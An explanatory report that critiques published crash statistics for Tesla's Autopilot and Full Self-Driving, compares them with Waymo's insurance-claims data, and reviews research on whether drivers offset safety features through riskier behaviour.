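In January 2017 NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it had opened after a fatal crash in Florida. It reported that airbag deployments per mile had dropped by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the lane-centring part of Autopilot. According to a footnote, the rates covered all miles after installation, including those with Autopilot off. That alone should have raised doubts, because if drivers had Autosteer on for a third of their miles, preventing every crash in those miles would have lowered the overall rate by only about a third.

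NHTSA published neither the number of crashes nor the mileage. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), by Quality Control Systems Corp., gives both. The firm, a small research company in Maryland, got the data through a freedom-of-information lawsuit 677 days after the announcement.

NHTSA counted 86 airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards. The rate fell 39%, from 1.33 per million miles to 0.81. But Tesla had installed Autosteer on many of the cars by software update, after their owners had already been driving them for some time, so the calculation needs each car's odometer reading at installation. For most cars, Tesla supplied only the last reading before installation, only the next reading after it, or neither. NHTSA left out the miles it could not assign to the period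 before or after installation.

| What Tesla supplied | Cars | Deployments before | Miles before (millions) | Deployments after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| One reading before and a later one after, with a gap between | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
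| Neither reading (NHTSA assumed Autosteer from new) | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The cars with no "before" mileage had 18 airbag deployments before installation, a fifth of the total. Those crashes raised the earlier rate because they were counted without any matching miles. The cars with a gap between readings covered about 58 million miles in the gap. NHTSA counted none of those miles, although they were 2.6 times the "before" mileage it did count for the same cars.

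We can make a rough correction by keeping only the cars in the first two rows and splitting the missing 58 million miles evenly between the two periods. That gives 68 deployments in 93.7 million miles before installation and 109 in 145 million miles after, or about 0.73 and 0.75 per million, so the drop disappears. The even split is a guess, but Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the gaps were largest among cars with the fewest recorded miles before installation, which suggests that NHTSA undercounted the earlier miles in particular.

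For the 5,714 cars with exact mileage, the firm found that airbag deployments rose 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 per million miles to 1.21. This is weak evidence that Autosteer caused crashes. There were only 32 deployments before installation and 64 after, so the interval for the increase runs from about 4% to 140%. The data also exclude cars wrecked before they got Autosteer, which hides some of the early crashes. Of the 86 cars whose airbags had gone off before installation, 83 were back on the road afterwards, a suspiciously high share. In the firm's regression, cars with more miles were less likely to have had a deployment, and the firm admitted this might mean that even these records were too inaccurate to settle the matter.

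NHTSA could have asked Tesla for data on the same models without Autopilot as a natural comparison group, but it did not. By May 2018 it was calling its own calculation "cursory". The crash counts were small but known, and most of the error came from the mileage in the denominator.

### Miles per crash, adjusted for roads and drivers

Tesla has published its own crash rates since 2018. *Tesla Car Safety Results Are Surprising In Q4 2019* (Kane, 2020) quotes a typical report. Tesla recorded one accident per 3.07 million miles with Autopilot on, one per 2.10 million with only its crash avoidance ("active safety") features on, and one per 1.64 million with neither. Tesla compared these rates with a US average of one per 479,000 miles, which made Autopilot look about six times safer than ordinary driving.

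The US average is the wrong comparison because it includes every crash the police recorded, while Tesla counted only those in which an airbag or other restraint deployed, usually at 12 mph or more. It is fairer to compare Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven without it. Those on Autopilot had 32% fewer crashes per mile in that quarter.

Most of that gap may come from road type. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimated how much, using two earlier studies. An MIT study of 25 Teslas found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of manual miles. A federal study that recorded 3,500 drivers in their own cars found 386 serious crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, a ratio of 2.01.

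Take the first quarter of 2021, when Tesla's figures came to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 with only the active safety features. Call the crash rate on freeways *r*, so that the rate on other roads is 2.01*r*. For Autopilot,

$$0.93\,r + 0.07 \times 2.01\,r = 23.9, \quad \text{so } r = 22.32$$

If Autopilot had covered the same mix of roads as the drivers in the federal study (28% freeway, 72% other), its rate would have been

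$$0.28 \times 22.32 + 0.72 \times 2.01 \times 22.32 \approx 38.6$$

The same steps change the figure for manual driving only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.4, because the mix was already close to the national one. Autopilot's advantage shrinks from 51% to 22%. Over all 11 quarters Goodall studied, the average advantage shrinks from 43% to 10%, and Autopilot had the higher adjusted rate in two of them.

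If Autopilot had no effect, its crash rate in Tesla's reports would be 0.93*r* + 0.14*r*, or 1.07*r*, and the rate for manual driving would be 1.71*r*. Autopilot would still seem to prevent 37% of crashes, only because people use it on motorways.

Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers. Weighting each age group's crash rate by its share of drivers gives Tesla owners 0.92 times the crash rate of the average driver in the study, and licensed drivers overall 1.02 times. Teslas driven by a typical mix of people would therefore crash about 11% more often than Tesla reported (1.02 ÷ 0.92 = 1.11). This adjustment affects comparisons with the public, but not the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving if the same owners do both.

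The remaining 10% depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01. The national figures in Cicchino, with 26% of miles and 10% of crashes on interstates, imply that other roads are about 3.2 times as dangerous per mile. Tesla's own data for 2025 give a ratio of about 3.5 for crashes that set off an airbag. With a ratio of 3, an Autopilot with no effect on safety would seem to prevent 53% of crashes, more than the 43% in Tesla's reports, and after adjustment Autopilot would have about 20% more crashes than manual driving. Airbag crashes in the federal study were slightly more common on freeways, which suggests a lower ratio, but there were only about nine of them. Road differences could therefore explain the whole gap, and the adjustment can't establish whether Autopilot helps a little or does some harm.

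Tesla then made its old figures harder to use. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, found that in January 2023 the company had rewritten all its past reports. It combined manual miles driven with and without active safety features, and said it had removed duplicates and crashes in which no restraint had deployed. Some correction was reasonable, but the new figures for manual driving don't fit the old ones. The combined rate should lie between the two original rates, but in 8 of 11 quarters it was higher than both. For another quarter's figures to be consistent, Teslas would have had to cover six times as many miles without active safety features as with them, although automatic braking turns itself on at the start of every drive.

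For the same 11 quarters, Autopilot's apparent advantage over manual driving rose from 43% to about 62%. Goodall lists possible explanations, including a different way of classifying crashes and the omission of some data, but does not choose between them, which only Tesla could do.

### The figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also turns at junctions, stops at traffic lights and drives on city streets, but it is still Level 2. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, prepared to win approval in Europe, contains far more data than the quarterly reports did. It gives collisions and miles for four types of road from January to October 2025, and the Dutch vehicle authority took part in auditing them. The table compares FSD in North America with manual driving there in Teslas that have active safety features. A major collision is one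 that fires an airbag or a similar restraint.

| Road | FSD: major collisions (per million miles) | Manual: major collisions (per million miles) | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 (0.118) | 2,430 (0.213) | −45% | −54% to −34% |
| Arterial | 29 (0.144) | 1,153 (0.459) | −69% | −78% to −55% |
| Urban collector | 162 (0.383) | 6,275 (0.760) | −50% | −57% to −41% |
| Local access | 49 (0.597) | 2,810 (0.999) | −40% | −55% to −21% |

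Across all roads, FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving. Adjusting manual driving to the same mix of roads as FSD reduces the difference to 49%. Road type matters less here than it did for Autopilot because owners also use FSD in town. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out chance, and a difference of about half is far larger than any in the Level 2 studies by HLDI or Cicchino.

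Uncontrolled differences in when and where drivers use FSD are a bigger worry than chance. Tesla states that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers' choices about when to use FSD may affect the comparison. It calls the results "observational associations". Driving conditions can matter a great deal. On the same dashboard, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 45% fewer major collisions per highway mile in Europe than in North America, the same reduction that Tesla reports for FSD on highways. Differences in roads, traffic and drivers are a more likely explanation for that gap than differences in the cars.

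There may be a weather effect in the quarterly data. On North American highways, manual driving had 0.24 major collisions per million miles in the winter quarter of 2025, compared with 0.19 in spring and summer. FSD had its lowest highway rate of the year in the winter quarter, 0.09, and its advantage was 60% in that quarter, compared with 38% in the next two. We would expect this pattern if drivers turned FSD off when it snowed, but with only 25 FSD collisions in the winter quarter, it could be chance.

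The comparison also depends on how crashes after a takeover are counted. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting rules use 30 seconds. Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique from November 2025, that drivers can need much longer than five seconds to respond to a surprise. The number of crashes that a longer window would move from manual driving to FSD is unknown, but the two highway rates would be equal if 104 of the 2,430 manual highway collisions, about 4%, belonged to FSD. A 30-second window would also wrongly count some crashes against FSD, because a driver may have deliberately switched it off and then made an unrelated mistake. Publishing the rates for both windows would show how much the choice matters.

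Koopman also points out that FSD's users are a select group. At the time, owners had driven about 6.4 billion miles with FSD, and about 2.9 million US cars were equipped for it, or only about 2,200 miles per car. Many owners of those cars must have used it rarely or never. Those who pay for it and use it a lot may be safer drivers, or may live where the roads are better.

Tesla's advertising uses a weaker comparison than the one in the table. Electrek reported that by 2026 the company's safety page listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, a ratio of 8. The FSD figure is based on 830 collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

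Tesla says it calculates the US figure from different data. It takes a federal sample of crashes in which at least one car needed towing, estimates the number of vehicles involved nationally, and divides by all the miles Americans drive. Many cars need towing even though no airbag went off, and those crashes count in the US figure but not in Tesla's. According to a June letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Tesla could have used a federal category for airbag deployments. The average American car is also more than 12 years old, so much of the gap reflects the difference between new and old cars.

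Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* summarises a Reuters investigation from May 2026, which found that the choice of which crashes to count had inflated Tesla's figures about threefold. Correcting for this would reduce the ratio of 8 to less than 3. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas and adjusting for road type gives a ratio of about 2. Koopman's version, which uses only the highway figures from late 2025, gives 1.8.

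Some of the criticisms are weaker than others. Koopman and the senators note that a violent crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, so Tesla misses some of the worst ones. That distorts the comparison with the public, but it should affect FSD and manually driven Teslas about equally. People also never report many crashes to the police, which makes human drivers look safer in the national figures. Reuters interviewed former employees who had labelled video from the cars, and seven of them said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them (Carrier Management, 2026). Their job was to look at failures, so their experience doesn't help us estimate how often failures happen.

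EVwire reports that in its first results from European customers, Tesla claimed FSD was 4.1 times safer, based on 12 collisions in about 102 million kilometres. Adjusting for the larger share of highway driving lowers that to about 3.4. Tesla reports a ratio of 5 for highways alone, but with only 3 collisions, the true ratio could be anything from about 2 to 25.

The Tesla data are the best published evidence that a Level 2 system might reduce crashes, but they are too weak to show that it does. A stronger test would compare the same drivers on the same stretches of road, in the same weather and at the same time of day, with FSD on and off. Tesla says it cannot currently sort its fleet data by weather or time of day.

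### Crash reports without a denominator

Regulators could check a carmaker's claims if they had both crash counts and miles driven. NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, gave them the crash counts. It requires makers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and it sets stricter reporting rules for driverless cars. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports more than 2,400 crashes with driver assistance and nearly 340 with automated driving between July 2021 and November 2023. Teslas accounted for most of the Level 2 reports.

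We can't tell from these numbers which system is safer, because the order doesn't require makers to report how many cars they have or how far the systems have driven. If one system has 1,000 reported crashes in 2 billion miles and another has 100 in 50 million, the first has ten times as many reports but a quarter of the crash rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes Tesla's large share to the size of its fleet, which is probably right, but nobody can confirm it without the mileage. Reporting also differs between makers. Teslas send in crash data automatically, but a maker of less connected cars may hear about a crash only from a customer or a lawyer.

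NHTSA designed the order to find defects, and a crash count is useful for that. Ten similar crashes into parked fire engines justify an investigation however many miles the cars have driven. In a 2026 notice about the programme, the agency called it an early-warning system and said it was not meant for comparing companies. But companies make comparisons anyway, and the public has no independent data to check them against.

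The order also became looser in June 2025. Makers no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a car was towed, and they have more time to file. Counts from before and after the change are not comparable, so a fall in reported crashes after mid-2025 would not be evidence of safer systems. The change also removed many of the less violent crashes from the data, and these are the most useful for statistics because they are the most common.

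Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA asking it to require the number of vehicles, miles travelled, road type and operating conditions, along with the data behind any public safety claim. They also complained that Tesla alone regularly withholds details of its crashes as confidential business information. With those details and a mileage figure for each system, outsiders could recalculate Tesla's rates using the 30-second window. Without road type, the rates would still mix motorways with city streets. Goodall's adjustment shows that road type would be the most valuable addition after mileage.

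### What Lemonade's price can show

In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade announced that Tesla owners would pay about half its usual rate per mile for miles driven with FSD on. Lemonade can tell those miles from the others because it gets data from the cars through a technical collaboration with Tesla. The discount is some evidence of fewer claims, since Lemonade presumably expects lower claims on those miles. It seems like stronger evidence than a carmaker's advertisement because an insurer that prices too low loses money. But outsiders can see only the price, which doesn't measure how many claims there were.

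The half-price rate for FSD miles could also be sound even if FSD prevented no crashes, because insurers need to predict claims but don't need to know what causes them. At Tesla's 2025 collision rates for manual driving, the mix of roads where people use FSD would produce about 22% fewer major collisions per mile than the mix where they drive manually. Good weather and careful owners could lower the cost of FSD miles further. The discount therefore doesn't imply that the software halves anyone's risk.

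Companies also set prices for other reasons. A young insurer may temporarily accept a loss to attract customers or to collect driving data that its competitors lack. A lower price may also change where people use the system. If FSD miles cost half as much to insure, owners have a reason to switch it on in places where they used to drive themselves, and the claims on those miles may be worse than the claims Lemonade based its rate on.

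Better evidence would be several years of claims per million miles, with FSD on and off, for the same customers. Lemonade is well placed to produce it because it can combine records of when the system was on with records of claims, which most researchers have had to study separately. If it keeps the discount for years without losing money on those customers, that would show FSD miles are cheap to insure. Showing why would still require comparing miles with FSD on and off on similar roads.

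### Claims when nobody shares the driving

Most of these difficulties go away when the car has no human driver. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare its liability claims with those of human drivers. An early version of the study covered 3.8 million miles, and the version published in December 2024 covers 25.3 million.

Swiss Re built the human baseline from more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles and adjusted it to the areas where Waymo operates. The table gives the number of claims human drivers would be expected to cause over Waymo's mileage.

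| Coverage | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Reduction against cars of model years 2018–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage liability | 78 | 9 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury liability | 26 | 2 | 92% | 90% |

The last column addresses Koopman's objection about Tesla, that a new car should not be compared with an old one. Newer cars with crash avoidance features did slightly better than the average car, but most of Waymo's advantage remained. The claim counts are small, so the reductions are uncertain. Allowing only for chance in Waymo's claims, the reduction is between about 78% and 95% for PDL claims and between about 72% and 99% for BI claims. Even the low ends are larger than any estimate for AEB.

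Claims work better for driverless cars than for Level 2 systems. The system is on for every mile, so the share of use in the dilution formula is 1, and the odometer gives the right denominator without any record of engagement. No driver can switch it off in the rain or take over five seconds before a crash, so nobody has to choose a time window for attributing crashes to the system. Each liability claim against the car concerns one driver, the software. With a Level 2 car, the human is legally responsible for supervising, and the claim looks the same whether the software steered badly, the driver stopped watching, or the driver had turned the system off a mile earlier.

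Liability claims also come from other people. Someone whose car a Waymo has damaged will report it to get paid, whether or not the taxi's sensors registered a collision. Small claims show up in the records because liability coverage, unlike collision coverage, has no deductible.

Waymo employees helped write the study, and Waymo, rather than a driver, chooses where and in what weather its cars operate. Matching the human baseline to the same areas only partly corrects for that selection. The baseline also includes freeway driving, which works against Waymo because crashes per mile are rarer on freeways and the taxis drove almost entirely on ordinary streets. Injury claims can take years to settle, and both of Waymo's were still open, so the count could change. Liability claims also leave out crashes that were someone else's fault, although a cautious car might avoid some of those too. Waymo's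 separate crash analysis, which Koopman mentions, found 79% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than a human benchmark that he considers much more careful than Tesla's. The two methods have different weaknesses, but their results roughly agree.

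## Do drivers offset the benefit by taking more risk?

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risks when they feel better protected. A driver who trusts automatic braking may follow more closely, drive faster or go out in weather they would once have avoided. In principle, this could cancel the entire safety benefit measured on a test track.

Long before AEB arrived, researchers argued about whether drivers offset the benefits of seat belts and antilock brakes by taking more risk. The strong version of the claim is that people return to their previous level of risk, so better engineering can't make them safer for long. The weak version is that the extra risk cancels only part of the safety gain. The evidence for the strong version is poor, while the evidence for the weak version is fairly good but varies a lot between features.

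### Wilde's thermostat

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, argued that drivers fully offset the benefit of safer cars, a theory he called risk homeostasis. In his account, people have a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain and lose by taking chances. If a safer car brings the risk they perceive below the target, they drive in a way that brings it back up. *Safety Incentive Programmes* (Wilde, 2011) compares this to a thermostat, which keeps a house at the same average temperature even with a better heater, until someone changes the setting. Wilde therefore prefers paying people for accident-free records to improving cars and roads.

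Wilde's theory concerns accidents per hour on the road or per person, not per mile. He accepts that accidents per mile fell greatly during the twentieth century, and argues that people used the improvement to travel more and faster.

The best-known evidence comes from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply, then returned to their old level within about a year as drivers found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. Wilde also cites a Finnish study in which researchers put reflector posts on 548 km of randomly chosen road and compared it with 586 km without them. Drivers went faster in the dark on the roads with posts, and the accident rate did not fall.

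These cases show that drivers respond to how dangerous a road feels, but not that they have a fixed target level of risk. Drivers who are learning to use the other side of the road would be careful for a while under almost any theory. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reports Elvik's objection that Wilde does not explain how people set the target or how anyone could measure it. Without a separate measurement, a supporter can explain any lasting fall in deaths by saying that the target fell.

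Drivers also have to notice a change in risk before they can offset it. An owner of a Mazda with early AEB would wait centuries, on average, for it to prevent one collision claim. Wilde allows for a lasting gap between target and actual risk if people consistently misjudge the danger, and most of AEB's benefit may fall under that exception.

John Adams, a supporter of Wilde, warned British legislators that drivers wearing seat belts would endanger pedestrians and cyclists enough to cancel the safety benefit. Parliament asked for studies, and Pfafferott reports in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design* that two years later Adams's fears had not come true. The statisticians Harvey and Durbin found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers after the 1983 seat belt law, but 8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13% more among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause of those increases. If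 belts did cause them, drivers still kept most of their own safety benefit, which fits the weak claim much better than the strong one.

### Peltzman's price of driving fast

In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety equipment that US regulators made compulsory in the 1960s, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. He found signs that drivers had taken more risk since the rules began. He reasoned that drivers want safety but also want what he called driving intensity, such as speed and thrills. Each extra mile per hour adds less danger in a safer car, so drivers tend to choose more intensity.

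The theory predicts that drivers will take more risk, but not how much more. They could drive slightly faster and keep most of the added safety. Peltzman estimated from US data for 1947 to 1972 that safety rules had not lowered the total death rate at all, because deaths had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians. People often cite this full offset as if it followed from the theory.

Peltzman's claim that riskier driving cancels out the lives saved by car safety regulation has not held up well. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed to other research in which seat belts and the new car designs substantially reduced deaths in cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) extended the data to 1981 and added factors such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. It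 found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved in cars. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the original model on richer data and found little or no offset.

Chirinko and Harper (1993) concluded in *Buckle up or slow down?* that offsetting was large enough to matter, though they could not estimate it precisely. According to Vrolix's summary, Evans and Graham studied all 50 states from 1975 to 1987 and found that belt laws cut deaths of car occupants by about 8%. In states with weaker enforcement, deaths rose by 9% among pedestrians and 14% among cyclists.

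These studies all had to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, so their results depend on what they assumed about income, alcohol, young drivers and speed. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most earlier tests found some offset but used totals for whole states or countries. Such totals can't show whether the drivers who got the equipment were the ones who changed their behaviour.

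### The arithmetic of an offset

Let *e* be the cut in risk that a feature would bring if nobody changed their behaviour, and *c* the rise in risk from changed behaviour. The feature multiplies the old risk by 1 − *e*, and the behaviour multiplies what is left by 1 + *c*, so

$$\text{net change} = (1 - e)(1 + c) - 1$$

Seat belts make a good example of a partial offset. According to Vrolix, they reduce the chance that a person in the front seat will die in a crash by 40% to 50%, so *e* is about 0.45. For *c*, we need to know how much faster people drive with a belt on and how much the extra speed matters. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, mentions a study with instrumented cars that found an increase of about 1%. *The Transport System and Transport Policy* (2023) gives a formula from a meta-analysis by Elvik and colleagues, in which deaths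 change with the ratio of new to old speed raised to the power 5.5. Since 1.01 to the power 5.5 is 1.056, *c* is 0.056, and

$$(1 - 0.45)(1 + 0.056) - 1 = -0.42$$

Belts would then reduce deaths in the front seats by 42% instead of 45%. Pedestrians are exposed to the extra speed but not protected by the belt, so for them *e* is 0 and the risk rises by 5.6%. Deaths can therefore shift towards people outside the car, as Peltzman found, even when drivers lose very little of their own benefit.

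For a full offset, the net change has to be zero, which happens when *c* = *e*/(1 − *e*). A feature that would cut injury crashes by 10% is fully offset if behaviour raises the risk by 11%:

$$(1 - 0.10)(1 + 0.111) - 1 = 0$$

Elvik's formula has an exponent of 3.9 for injury crashes, so drivers would cancel a feature that cuts those crashes by about 10% if they drove 2.7% faster, at 61.6 km/h instead of 60. To cancel a feature that halves injury crashes, they would have to double their risk by driving at about 72 km/h. Drivers could speed up by 1.6 km/h without noticing, but hardly by 12 km/h, so a full offset is much more plausible for features with small benefits.

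Leonard Evans, who worked at General Motors, put known cases on a similar scale in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), and they vary widely. Evans judged the offset for seat belts to be close to zero, and thought belted drivers might even be slightly more careful. In one experiment on a private road, drivers waited to cross in front of an oncoming car. Giving the waiting car stronger acceleration added half a second of safety margin, and drivers used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps. Painted pedestrian crossings are at the far end of the scale. In a five-year study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted crossings, cars hit pedestrians at about twice the rate per person crossing at the painted ones.

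In Hedlund's framework, which Vrolix describes, drivers are likely to compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, it affects how they drive or feel, they have something to gain by changing their behaviour, and they are free to change it. AEB largely doesn't meet the first condition, because most drivers seldom feel it work. Antilock brakes and ACC meet all four much better, and researchers have found the clearest changes in behaviour with these two systems.

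### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the car can still steer and usually stops sooner on a wet road. They had a clear advantage on test tracks. A 1986 German forecast was that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

The best experiment on risk compensation in cars is still a study of antilock brakes in a Munich taxi fleet, which Aschenbrenner and Biehl describe in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. Researchers randomly assigned drivers to otherwise identical taxis with or without antilock brakes. This avoids the problem that weakens most claims studies, where careful people may choose the safer car. The researchers collected accident records from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

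The taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers took corners more sharply, held their lanes less accurately, went faster, braked very hard more often and got into more conflicts, meaning situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of accident records, the two groups' accidents were similar in number and severity, but the taxis with antilock brakes had more on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

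Wilde cites the experiment as support for risk homeostasis. Evans read the early results differently. The crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented, so overall harm would have fallen. The behavioural results are convincing under either reading. But the accident results don't prove a full offset, because nobody knows how large the benefit would have been if driving had not changed. If it was 10% to 15%, drivers must have raised their risk by 11% to 18% to cancel it. If it was only 2%, a very small change in driving would have cancelled it, and a single taxi fleet could not have revealed a net effect of that size.

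Studies of private cars suggest that the benefit of antilock brakes was small. In 1994 HLDI compared seven General Motors models that had no antilock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard in 1992, so buyers did not choose the brakes separately. It found no change in the frequency or severity of claims. In Canadian insurance data from the same year, which Evans also reports, cars with antilock brakes had 9% fewer claims but a 10% higher average payment, so total payments were about the same (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1.00).

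Evans then used police reports from five states to study the same seven models. The ratio of wet-road to dry-road crashes was about 10% lower for cars with antilock brakes than for cars without them. If a fifth of all crashes happen on wet roads, 10% fewer of those crashes would lower the total by 2%, too little for HLDI's study to have detected. The claims data are therefore consistent with either a small benefit or none.

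On wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, with standard errors of 8 and 14 points. At those rates, a group of cars that would have had 100 crashes of each type without antilock brakes would have 68 and 130 with them, a total of 198 instead of 200.

The extra rear impacts on cars with better brakes can be explained without any change in how their drivers behaved, even though they look like risk compensation. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room, and in the early 1990s that driver often had ordinary brakes. These extra crashes would also be hard to find in HLDI's records for the equipped cars, because the insurer of the driver behind normally pays for them.

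The increases in run-off-road crashes and rollovers are harder to dismiss. Evans found that the relative risk of rollover was 39% higher with antilock brakes. Another study of General Motors cars found that those with antilock brakes had fewer crashes that killed people outside the car, but about 24% more that killed the car's own occupants. NHTSA concluded that the rise in single-vehicle crashes almost completely offset the brakes' advantage, and began a research programme to find the cause.

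Drivers may offset some of the benefit of antilock brakes by driving faster. Evans found that Oregon owners of cars with antilock brakes had 18% more speeding convictions, relative to other offences, than owners of the previous year's models. But newer cars may attract faster drivers whatever their brakes, and the study did not correct for that. Drivers may also follow more closely. According to Vrolix's summary of a study by Sagberg and colleagues, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, Oslo taxis with antilock brakes followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds and other taxis by 2.8, a difference of 13 metres at 80 km/h. Being able to steer while braking may also offset some of the benefit. A driver whose wheels lock slides more or less straight on, whereas one who can still steer may swerve off the road and overturn.

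Later studies mostly confirmed that the total number of crashes had barely changed. In 2000, an analysis by Hertz that included cars whose owners had paid extra for antilock brakes found that the only harm still statistically significant was an increase in rollovers, but it was large enough to cancel most of the benefit. In 2004, Delaney and Newstead examined Australian police reports from 1987 to 1998 and found fewer collisions between vehicles, 36% more cars running off the road and no net change in crashes. The mix of crashes clearly changed, but it is still uncertain how much of that was due to riskier driving. The Munich experiment is the main reason to think that some of it was.

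### Cruise control and speeding

Drivers choose the speed for ACC, so if it makes them more comfortable, they can take more risk by choosing a higher one. *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, an IIHS study led by Sam Monfort, compared how often people sped with and without these systems. Forty drivers from the Boston area each had a 2016 Range Rover Evoque or a 2017 Volvo S90 for about four weeks. They exceeded the limit 77% of the time when driving manually and 95% of the time with ACC. With lane centring added, the figures were 77% manually and 96% with both systems.

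Streetsblog USA (2021) reports that drivers using adaptive cruise control averaged 8 mph over the limit on 55 mph roads and about 5 mph over on 60 and 65 mph roads. IIHS estimated that the higher speeds raised the risk of a fatal crash by 10%, but news reports disagree about the baseline. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Safety Institute Finds Adaptive Cruise Control Raises Fatal Crash Risk* (2021) compares these drivers with people driving manually, whereas Streetsblog USA compares them with people who don't speed.

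The risk of driving with adaptive cruise control (ACC) should be compared only with the risk of manual driving, not with that of driving at the limit, because manual drivers were already speeding most of the time. ACC made them speed slightly faster and more constantly. By Elvik's formula, driving at 63 mph in a 55 mph zone more than doubles the risk of death compared with driving at the limit. A 10% rise in that risk takes only 1.7% more speed, or about 1 mph on a motorway.

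The study doesn't show that ACC caused all of the difference. Drivers may switch it on when the road is clear and they want to go fast. A constant speed can also make speeding look more common. Someone who sets the car to 5 mph over the limit is speeding the whole time, while a manual driver who averages the same speed will sometimes drift below the limit.

The 10% is also an estimate of *c* alone. In IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed*, Monfort says that ACC has safety benefits, which drivers might cancel out. To offset the 10%, ACC would have to prevent about 9% of fatal crashes at unchanged speed (0.10 ÷ 1.10). That would be hard because extra speed makes every kind of crash worse, while ACC with lane centring mainly addresses rear-end and lane-departure crashes. These make up roughly 60% of interstate crashes, based on the earlier figures of 6% and 10% of all crashes.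 If fatal crashes divide up the same way, the system would have to prevent about 15% of the ones it can address to offset the speeding.

It is less clear whether ACC also changes following distance. In a 1998 simulator study by Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis, drivers with ACC went faster, had shorter minimum gaps and braked harder, whatever their usual driving style. A 1995 field trial of a prototype also found higher speeds and shorter gaps. Another experiment, with 12 drivers, found no difference in speed or gaps. The more recent studies that Cicchino cites found longer gaps and gentler braking. In one of them, a 2023 study of Cadillac drivers, hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than with ACC or manual driving in similar conditions.

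The difference may come from the cars. A driver using ACC can choose only from the gaps the maker offers, and the maker can leave out short ones, but the driver can usually choose the top speed. If that is right, people will compensate mainly through speed, and limiting how far above the posted speed ACC can go would protect its benefit more than better sensors would. Makers would have a commercial reason not to impose such a limit.

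### What claims can settle

Insurers pay for crashes however the driver was behaving, so HLDI's estimates already include the effect of any extra risk-taking. PDL claims fell by 13% with early AEB on Mazdas, which makes (1 − *e*)(1 + *c*) equal to 0.87. It would have been 1 if drivers had fully offset the benefit. Claims are counted per insured vehicle year, so the estimates also include any crashes that happened because people drove more miles in a car that felt safer. PDL claims fell in all three size groups, which shows that drivers did not simply exchange small crashes for violent ones. PARTS's mileage check also found no sign of the extra rear impacts that came with antilock brakes.

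For AEB, the strong claim fails unless careful buyers account for the whole reduction. That is unlikely, because collision claims fell much less. But we can't work out both *e* and *c* from the 13% fall in claims alone, because every row of this table would produce it.

| Change in risk from behaviour (*c*) | Cut in PDL claims at unchanged behaviour (*e*) |
|---|---|
| −5% (drivers become more careful) | 8% |
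| 0 | 13% |
| +5% | 17% |
| +10% | 21% |
| +25% | 30% |

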